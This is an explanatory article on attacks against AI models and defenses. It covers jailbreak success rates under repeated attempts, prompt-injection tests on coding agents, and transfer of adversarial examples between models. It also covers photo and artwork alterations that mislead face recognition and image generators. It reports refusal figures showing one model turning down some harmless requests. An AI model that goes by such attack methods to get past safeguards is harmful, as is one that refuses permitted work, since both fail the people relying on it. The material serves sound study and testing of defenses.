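# General-Purpose AI Capabilities as Tools for Both Attack and Defense

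## What makes a capability general, and how attack and defense are compared

An AI model that finds a security flaw in a program's source code gives the same report to the owner who will fix the flaw and to the intruder who will use it. Systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now find such flaws in real software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI in general in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts: the abilities that let an attacker discover flaws quickly also let a defender find and repair them first. It is uncertain which side gains more. Specialists discuss this question in terms of the offense-defense balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them.

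An intruder who reads the report of a flaw has to turn the flaw into a working attack. An owner who reads it has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. By one common argument, the owner must do this for every flaw, while the intruder needs only one. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors need to know an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and no standard methods exist for assuring its quality. Attackers can try the tool without that assurance.

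AI models are also targets. People trick them into misreading images, ignoring their instructions or answering requests they should refuse, and developers use the same tricks on their own models to find weak points. The field that studies this is called adversarial machine learning.

### Generality across inputs, models and tasks

A technique is task-agnostic if it works without being rebuilt for each model, input or task. A technique can generalize across any one of these without generalizing across the other two.

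Generality across inputs is easiest to see with images. A model turns each image into a long series of numbers, called features, and bases its later decisions on them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes a case in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign-recognition model misread them. Many adversarial examples are made for a single input, but a universal attack works on many. In another experiment the taxonomy covers, researchers computed one small pattern that made a model misclassify most of the images they added it to.

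For language models, the corresponding attack is the jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests, so the attacker does not have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

Transfer is generality across models. An attack transfers if it works not only against the model it was made for but also against one the attacker never examined. The universal image patterns transferred too, between neural networks of different designs. But generality across images and generality across models are separate properties, and an attack could in principle have either one alone. A pattern could work on a thousand images but against only one model, while the changes made to a single photograph could fool ten models but not work on any other photograph.

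Generality across tasks is a property of the model more than of the attack. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then reuse as the base for many applications. Bengio and colleagues use the wider term general-purpose AI for models and systems that can perform many kinds of task in different contexts. The code-reading model is general-purpose because it can also translate a letter or summarize a contract. This makes it hard to withhold its code-reading ability without affecting the others.

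### What the attacker can see

An attack's reach also depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, including its training data and design, from black-box attackers, who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and may know a model's design but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has close to white-box knowledge, while a customer who uses a commercial model through a website has only black-box access.

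Attackers can succeed without access to a model's internals. Against image classifiers and similar models, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also use transfer, which means building a substitute model, using its internals to develop an attack, and then applying that attack to the closed target. Researchers still test defenses against white-box attackers, mainly to learn the worst case. These tests include adaptive attackers, who know or learn how a defense works and change the attack accordingly.

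Software security has its own vocabulary:

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security.
- An exploit is a working way of using that flaw.
- A patch is the change to the software that repairs it.
- A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before anyone has disclosed it or a fix exists.
- The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and users having it installed. During that time attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

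### How each side measures success

The usual measure for attacks on AI models is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its stated goal. Whether the rate is based on attempts or targets matters a good deal, as the next part shows.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so evaluations must also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 300 election-related prompts that broke its rules and 300 that did not. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the first group and refused none of the second. Cybersecurity is harder because legitimate and malicious requests look so alike. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for several models on 122 coding prompts, each run ten times. Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests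 and completed 99.82% of the harmless and dual-use ones (dual-use requests could serve either attack or defense). Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests, 92.37%, but completed only 91.55% of the others. A security team might well prefer Opus 5, while someone worried about misuse might prefer Sonnet 5.

Two further measures are cost per success and time to repair. If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, that is ten dollars. Time to repair is the time from the discovery of a flaw until users have the patch. It matters most in software, where one exploit can work on every unpatched machine.

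All of these figures depend on how success is judged. With jailbreaks, the judge is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If a is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average T × a + F × (1 − a). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on the two systems.

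By this formula, judge errors distort the measured rate even more when defenses are strong. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches every real success but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven recorded successes are errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model unchanged requests several times. The measured success rate was 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as judge, and 42% by the researchers' own informal reading.

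### Why small failure rates matter under repetition

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and an attacker makes n = 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 5,000. A defense that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts is therefore weak protection if attempts take little effort, and attackers can automate them.

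Repeated attempts also spoil many published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers had drawn 392 responses to each request and kept the best for the new method, but had drawn only one response for the old method. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates measure different things. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

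The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Neither is quite true in practice, so its predictions can be far too high. Anthropic's July 2026 results come from a test in which an automated attacker used prompt injection, hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working on code. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in 13. On a different prompt injection test, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

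The most likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If two requests each have a 0.1% chance of being broken per attempt, the expected share broken after 1,000 attempts on each is about 63%. If one has a 0.2% chance and the other can never be broken, the average chance is the same, but the expected share is about 43% and can never pass 50%. In the Opus 5 test, the roughly 45 successful attempts came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, and no attempt succeeded in the other 27. This only partly helps the defender, since an attacker who can choose targets will pick the weak ones.

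Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by assuming that the chances of success for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts, N, the share of requests still unbroken is about C × N^(−α), where C is a constant and α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to about 40% of its previous value. Under the simple formula with p = 0.1%, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would reduce it from 37% to less than 0.01%.

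Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of jailbreak methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test limited to one attempt may therefore misidentify the more dangerous attack.

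Attempts can also influence one another. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. A defender who notices the attempts and closes the account reduces that chance to zero. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection with each repeated attempt, so a laboratory test with 200 unpenalized attempts is harsher than most real conditions. If a model always returns the same answer to the same input, repeating that input gains the attacker nothing.

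### What keeping pace could mean

Defenses could keep pace with attacks in three ways, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

How much a defense seems to improve depends on whether one counts successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with extended reasoning, a more than twelvefold drop. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. The attacker had been tuned on an earlier set of models, which may make Opus 5 look more resistant than it is.

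Each successful attack may cost more. In the same test, the average number of attempts per success rose from about 14 to about 180. The defender keeps this advantage if the price of an attempt stays the same. But the cost of a success is c/p, the price of an attempt divided by its probability of success, so if cheaper AI cuts that price by a factor of twelve, the attacker's cost per success returns to roughly its original level.

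The period of exposure may become shorter. At 100 attempts a day and a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker with ten days has the 63% chance calculated above, while an attacker with one day has a 9.5% chance. Time matters even more for software flaws, because a reliable exploit succeeds on nearly every try until the patch is installed. Attackers now turn flaws into exploits so fast that this affects the intervals between disclosure, the release of a patch and its installation, according to a threat report that Bengio and colleagues cite. A defender who repairs flaws faster than before can therefore still be exposed for longer if attackers have sped up more.

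## Why an attack made for one model works on others

An attack developed on a substitute model often also works on a closed target model, even when the two differ in design, training data and every learned parameter. Researchers first reported this transfer in 2013, have measured it mostly on image classifiers, and still disagree about its cause.

The textbook version starts with an image x, its correct label y and the stand-in f. A loss function L measures how wrong a model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change d to the image that

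maximizes L(f(x + d), y), with the size of d at most e.

Size often means the largest change to any single pixel. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, e = 10 lets every pixel become up to 10 steps lighter or darker. The calculation follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. Computing the gradient requires access to the internals of f but doesn't involve the closed model g. Researchers then run g on the altered images and count its errors.

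Studies of these attacks do not all count the same thing as a success. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, counts every answer that differs from the correct label. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) counts the images on which the model's answer changes. If a model misreads 20% of ordinary photographs, an attack that does nothing scores 20% on the first measure and zero on the second.

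The d in the formula is specific to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as a single d, within a size limit, for which f(x + d) differs from f(x) on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all images. If δ = 0.2, the same d must change the model's answer on at least 80% of images.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect by addition. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs in images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the products and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a cat scores +0.6.

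An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which hardly anyone would notice. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the classifier labels the image "dog". If n pixels with weights of average size m each change by e, the score shifts by e × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even when e stays small. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

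Suppose a second classifier, trained on other photographs, has weights of the same size as the first's, and their signs agree on 90% of the pixels. The altered image lowers its score by 0.0001 × (9,000 − 1,000) = 0.8. If it gave the original cat +0.6, it now gives −0.2 and also labels the image a dog. With 70% agreement the drop is only 0.4 and the attack fails, but an attacker who doubles the change to each pixel gets a drop of 0.8 and succeeds. With 50% agreement the attack does not transfer at any size. The same pattern also works on other cat photographs, because it depends on the weights and not on the photograph. With it added, the first classifier labels as a dog every cat that scored below 1.0.

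Real linear classifiers behave much like this. One that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which Goodfellow and colleagues raised to 99% by changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, though a change that large is easy to see. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows that two such classifiers trained on different samples of these digits learn similar weights. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to linear, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Changing each pixel by about one brightness step made GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, misread a picture.

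### The first measurements

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. They altered test images just enough for one network to misread all of them. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misread 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers increased the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the attacked network, misread 98% of the more heavily altered images, so in this small test, at least, shared data mattered more than shared design.

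Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to five techniques, some of which have little in common with neural networks. They made adversarial digits for a logistic regression model, a linear classifier of the kind just described. A support vector machine misread 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. The deep network was the most resistant, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% of adversarial digits, depending on which technique they were made for, deep networks included. A vote among five different models misread up to 44.14%. The researchers also attacked two commercial classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each 800 queries, trained a logistic regression stand-in on the answers, and used it to produce new inputs. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of these wrong and Google's 88.94%.

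Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied universal perturbations, single patterns that can change a network's answer when added to many different images. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, to compute one pattern for each of six networks. No pattern changed any pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. On 50,000 other photographs, each pattern changed the answer of the network it was made for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the time, and the answers of the other five networks between 39.2% and 74.0% of the time. Even a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

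### Why models share weak points

One explanation is that models trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, including ones that an attacker can easily reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function h that turns an input into a number, and writes the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y × h(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A feature that is useful but not robust, such as the cat score above, predicts the label well on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a model from using such features.

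The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It altered each training picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set shows dogs labeled as ships, for example. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labeled test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so the training set consistently associated what a person could see with the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

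The account also predicts which models an attack will work on. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those pictures.

However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that fragile features lose most of their usefulness under a different training paradigm (a broad approach to learning, such as learning without labels), and that adversarial examples transfer poorly between paradigms. Fragile features therefore depend partly on how a model learns, not only on the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that examples made on a robust stand-in transfer better than those made on a standard one, so robust features must also contribute to transfer. This advantage shrinks if the stand-in is made too robust.

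In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's answer switches. They measured how far an image must move to reach each model's boundary, and how far apart two models' boundaries lie in that direction. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance to either. In one test with digit networks, the boundary of the model used to create the attack was 1.64 units away in the attack direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 units from it. The attack moved the image 5 units, well past both boundaries.

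An attacker also has many directions to choose from. For a pair of simple digit networks, Tramèr and colleagues found on average about 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled the stand-in, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the type then usual for images, about 15 directions fooled the stand-in and about 2 of these fooled the target. Transfer is common but not inevitable, even between models that are each easy to attack directly. Tramèr and colleagues built an altered version of the digits on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

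Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put numbers on what makes one pair of models worse than another. For small changes, measured as straight-line distance, the loss on the target rises by roughly

e × (steepness of the target's loss) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients of the stand-in and the target. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. In the invented example with 90% agreement, cos θ is 0.8, and the second classifier's score fell by 0.8 where the first one's fell by 1.0. The formula leaves out the stability of the stand-in. If its loss changes a great deal whenever someone retrains it on a new sample, an attack may exploit a quirk that no other model has.

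All of this depends on model complexity. Within one learning method, more complex models tend to have steeper losses, which makes them easier to attack. Simpler models usually make better stand-ins because their losses are steadier. This helps explain how a plain logistic regression could work as a stand-in for attacking Amazon's and Google's models.

These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. If models share features, their gradients would point in similar directions, and this alignment would show up as decision boundaries that lie close together. The dispute is over where the shared features come from. If they come from the data, any accurate model trained on similar data will learn them. If the training method also contributes substantially, a company could reduce the transfer of attacks by training its model differently from the public models that attackers use as stand-ins.

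### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

In 2024 two research groups independently found that images designed to jailbreak one vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, seemed not to work on others. This was puzzling because text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers do transfer. In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Attacks on the input can transfer because models trained for similar purposes react similarly to the same input. Attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from that input, generally do not transfer because each model arranges those numbers differently.

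It has been proved for a simple case that attacks on a model's input transfer to another model, while attacks on its internal numbers generally do not. In this case, two networks give identical answers to every input, but the second stores its internal numbers in a randomly rotated coordinate system. An attack on the input does exactly the same harm to both. An attack that adds a fixed change to the first network's internal numbers will push the second in the wrong direction half of the time, and its average strength there is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of internal dimensions. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

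The experiments mostly support this explanation. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting point. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones. Changes at an inner layer transferred much less well, though some at the first layer, where the networks have had little chance to diverge, transferred somewhat. For language models, the researchers optimized a string of 80 internal vectors that no typed text could produce. It often jailbroke the attacked model but rarely affected independently developed ones.

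Internal attacks can transfer between models whose internal numbers are aligned. When the researchers fine-tuned one Llama model in several ways, the attacks transferred among the 13 resulting versions. The average cosine similarity between the internal numbers of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Many products built on one open-weight model may therefore share weaknesses to both types of attack. The same issue arises with the shared encoders of foundation models.

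This would explain the failed image jailbreaks. In the vision-language models tested, a separate component converts a picture into internal numbers for the language part, and each model's component does this differently. A picture therefore acts on the language part more like a change to its internal state than like ordinary input. Text attacks did transfer between these models, though unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimized text against two of 16 models at a time and tested it on the other 14. A single attack could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the test requests, depending on the model.

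A defender should not rely on the barrier to transferring image attacks between models. The study covers only models with a separate converting component, the attacks with internal vectors worked inconsistently even on the models they were made for, and real networks differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the internal representations of larger models are becoming more alike, which would make such attacks easier to transfer.

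### How far published transfer rates can be compared

Hundreds of papers report new ways to improve transfer, and many of their comparisons are unreliable. Wang and colleagues reran the methods on the same 1,000 images, with changes limited to 16 brightness steps per pixel. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the stand-in. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of altered images that each model misclassified. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer, which has a quite different design.

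| Attack method | ResNet-50 (stand-in) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

An attack's success on the stand-in model hardly predicts its success on other models. All four methods fool the stand-in, ResNet-50, nearly every time, but their success rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 90.6%. The two strongest methods, MEF and OPS, avoid relying on quirks of the stand-in. MEF looks for changes that still work when the image varies slightly, and OPS calculates its changes over many randomly varied versions of the image and the model.

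Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods do worse than older ones their inventors could have compared them with. The older VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across 13 models and defenses, while the newer AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some inventors compared methods of different types, which inflates the apparent gain because the types can be combined. Others tested altered images at a numerical precision that ordinary image files cannot store, so saving the images might remove part of the attack. Many strong methods also need far more computation, and Wang and colleagues want future papers to report how much.

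Their own averages also need care because they include the stand-in. Without it, the average for repeated gradient steps falls from 27.7% to 21.7%. The attacker's goal affects success rates even more. The rates in the table count any wrong answer as a success, and forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder. One method designed to do this succeeded on every image with ResNet-50 but on only 6.2% with VGG-16 and 0.9% with ViT.

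### Testing closed systems with stand-ins

Defenders can use transfer too. A hospital or a bank that buys a closed image classifier can make adversarial examples on public models and see how many of them the product misclassifies, without asking the vendor for its parameters. Each success demonstrates a real weakness, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the product is safe. According to the table, a tester who tried only the momentum method on ViT would have estimated the risk at 14.5%, although OPS reaches 90.6%.

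Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every attack from every possible stand-in would take too much computation, and propose choosing a small, varied set of stand-ins. They select by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1. To compute it, a tester feeds the same inputs to two networks, records which inputs each network treats as alike, and compares the two records. This requires some access to the product's internals, so the method suits a developer testing a model before release better than an outside buyer.

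Most convolutional image networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another. Cox and Bunzel suggest using more than two stand-ins, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35. The similar ones probably share most weak points with the product, while the dissimilar ones may reveal weak points that the others don't. A regression, a statistical fit to the measured results, would then estimate the overall risk.

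Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so the accuracy of such estimates is unknown. Earlier work that they cite found CKA useful for predicting transfer between image networks. But Gupta and colleagues measured scores as high as 0.99 between some independently developed language models, even though internal attacks rarely transferred within that group. A high score therefore does not guarantee that every type of attack will transfer.

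### Training on adversarial examples

The most direct defense is to put the attack into the training. In adversarial training, the developer adjusts the model to minimize the average, over the training data, of

the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all permitted changes d.

The developer repeatedly uses the attacker's own calculation to find damaging changes to the training images, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, this makes fragile features useless to the model, so it has to rely on robust ones. The model may lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because the fragile features were helping there.

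Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training in 2014. It cut a digit-recognition network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On examples made for a version of the network without this training, the error rate was 19.6%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. However, their attack took a single gradient step, and later attacks take many.

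Testing a model only with direct attacks can also overstate its protection. When Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained a target network, the gap between its boundary and the stand-in's grew from 0.32 to 0.63 units, still far too little to stop an attack of 5 units. They argue that such training can spoil the gradients that a direct attacker follows while barely moving the boundary. An attacker who uses a stand-in doesn't need those gradients.

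More recent figures are hard to interpret. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, switching from the weakest attack in the table to MEF raised the adversarially trained model's error rate only from 39.7% to 47.6%, while VGG-16's rose from 36.5% to 95.3%. Adversarial training evidently reduces the gains from better attacks. But the rates include mistakes the model would make on unaltered images, which the benchmark does not list, and one method that retunes the stand-in reached 70.8% against the adversarially trained model.

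The main limit is that the training gives no assurance against changes outside the permitted set, which the developer has to choose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on ten universal perturbations and then computed a new one for it. The new perturbation still changed the network's answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the retraining. Many different perturbations can fool the same network, so training it to resist ten of them leaves many others that still work.

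Protection against one type of change can weaken a model against another. Suppose adversarial training leads the cat classifier to ignore most of the image and put a weight of 0.1 on just 100 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.01 now shifts the score by only 0.1, where it used to shift it by 1.0. But a small sticker can turn pixels from black to white, and each important pixel it covers can shift the score by up to 0.1. Covering ten of them can therefore shift the score by 1.0, which would have taken a hundred pixels with the original classifier. Cox and Bunzel cite research that found such trade-offs in real models, and recommend testing against several types and sizes of change.

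## Attack techniques used to protect people and systems

People and companies also use adversarial techniques to protect themselves from AI systems that others control. People alter their photographs to defeat face recognition, and artists alter their pictures so image generators learn the wrong style. Companies plant text that misleads AI agents breaking into their networks. The protector usually doesn't know which model the other side uses, or will use next year, so the technique has to work on models it wasn't designed for.

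### Photographs altered to defeat face recognition

A face recognition system computes features from a new photograph and looks for the closest match among photographs of people whose names it already has. Companies collect many of these named photographs from social media. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a tool that slightly changes a person's photographs before they go online. Given a photograph x of the user and a photograph t of someone with very different features, Fawkes looks for the change d that

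minimizes the distance between Φ(x + d) and Φ(t), with the visible size of d below a limit,

where Φ is the part of a model that computes features. People still see the user in the altered picture, but a model that learns from it associates the user's name with features close to the other person's. When a security camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the user, the features no longer fit the name and the model picks someone else. Specialists call this data poisoning, because it corrupts the material a model learns from.

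The user has to compute the change on a stand-in for Φ. Shan and colleagues found that the protection weakened when the other side used a different model. They uploaded 50 altered pictures of one of the researchers to three commercial services, then tested whether each service could recognize 32 other pictures of the same person. With an ordinary stand-in, Microsoft's service failed on all 32 pictures, Amazon's on 34% and Face++ on none. With an adversarially trained stand-in, all three failed on every picture, which fits the finding that examples made on robust models transfer better.

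*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) reports much worse results for Fawkes in a larger test with photographs of 530 people, 100 of whom had protection. For Amazon's service, the researchers added a million pictures of other faces. They also tested their own tool, also called LowKey, which computes its changes on four models at once. The table gives the share of new, unaltered photographs for which each service found the right person.

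| Service and test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters because police often want a list of suspects rather than a single name. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute Fawkes's poor results partly to its designers' assumption that a company trains its model on each person's pictures. High-performing systems instead compare features from a large pretrained network. The original commercial tests also used very few pictures.

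Computing the changes on several stand-in networks worked much better than using one. In a further test on eight networks, when the changes were computed on a single network, another network could still list the right person among 50 candidates up to 53% of the time. With LowKey's four stand-ins, the highest rate was 5.5%.

### The disadvantage of moving first

A user who posts a photograph altered to evade facial recognition can't change the copies that others have already collected, but the company that collected them can choose its model later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this makes lasting protection impossible. They protected 20 people, one at a time, by altering all of each person's online pictures. An older model got 55% to 77% of new photographs of these people wrong, compared with 8% for people without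 protection. But a model that the researchers trained using the public protection tools made no more errors on protected people than on anyone else.

A company that knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for newer models. Neither the original Fawkes of July 2020 nor its update of April 2021 worked against MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. The researchers knew of no face recognition service that used CLIP, so this result shows only that a company could have defeated LowKey this way. Similarly, adversarial pictures made with leading image classifiers of 2015 fooled other classifiers of that time but had almost no effect on much later ones.

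Updating the tool doesn't restore the protection. With the new version of Fawkes, one model misidentified every photograph, but its error rate was only 6% if half of a user's pictures still carried the old version. Even one unaltered picture online can greatly reduce the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, in which each side responds to the other's latest move. A company can ignore all newer pictures and apply a better model to the old ones, because faces change slowly enough for a picture taken at 20 to identify someone at 30.

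The value of moving second can be put in a formula. Let E(d, f) be the share of new photographs that model f gets wrong when the user has altered the old ones with d. A user who commits first can count on

the maximum over d of the minimum over f of E(d, f),

while a user who can wait for the company to commit gets

the minimum over f of the maximum over d of E(d, f),

which is never smaller and can be much larger. Suppose there are two alterations and two models, and each alteration completely fools one model and has no effect on the other. If the user goes first, the company picks the model that the alteration doesn't fool, and E is zero. If the company goes first, the user picks the alteration that fools its model, and E is 100%.

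This result doesn't depend on who counts as the attacker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use the usual data poisoning terms, calling the user the attacker and the company the defender, even though the company is invading someone's privacy. The order reverses when a person wears specially printed glasses to confuse a camera. The camera's owner has already committed to a model, and the wearer can adapt to it if they can find out enough about it. But if the owner keeps the footage, a better model may recognize the wearer a year later.

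Shan and colleagues acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof and advised users to also remove their names from unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues hoped for legislation instead. Their strongest criticism is that people who trust such a tool may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and may end up worse off than if they had not used it.

### Artworks altered to mislead image generators

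Anyone with a few pictures by an artist can fine-tune an image generator to imitate the artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes small changes to artworks before the artist publishes them. A generator trained on the altered works learns a distorted version of the style, so it produces pictures in a recognizably different style. The changes have to work whichever generator the imitator chooses and however they train it.

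In the original tests, imitation failed in only 4% of cases with unprotected art and succeeded in only 6% of cases with protected art. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated from these figures that people should prefer the imitation made from protected art in at most 10% of side-by-side comparisons. A preference of 50% would mean that the protection made no difference.

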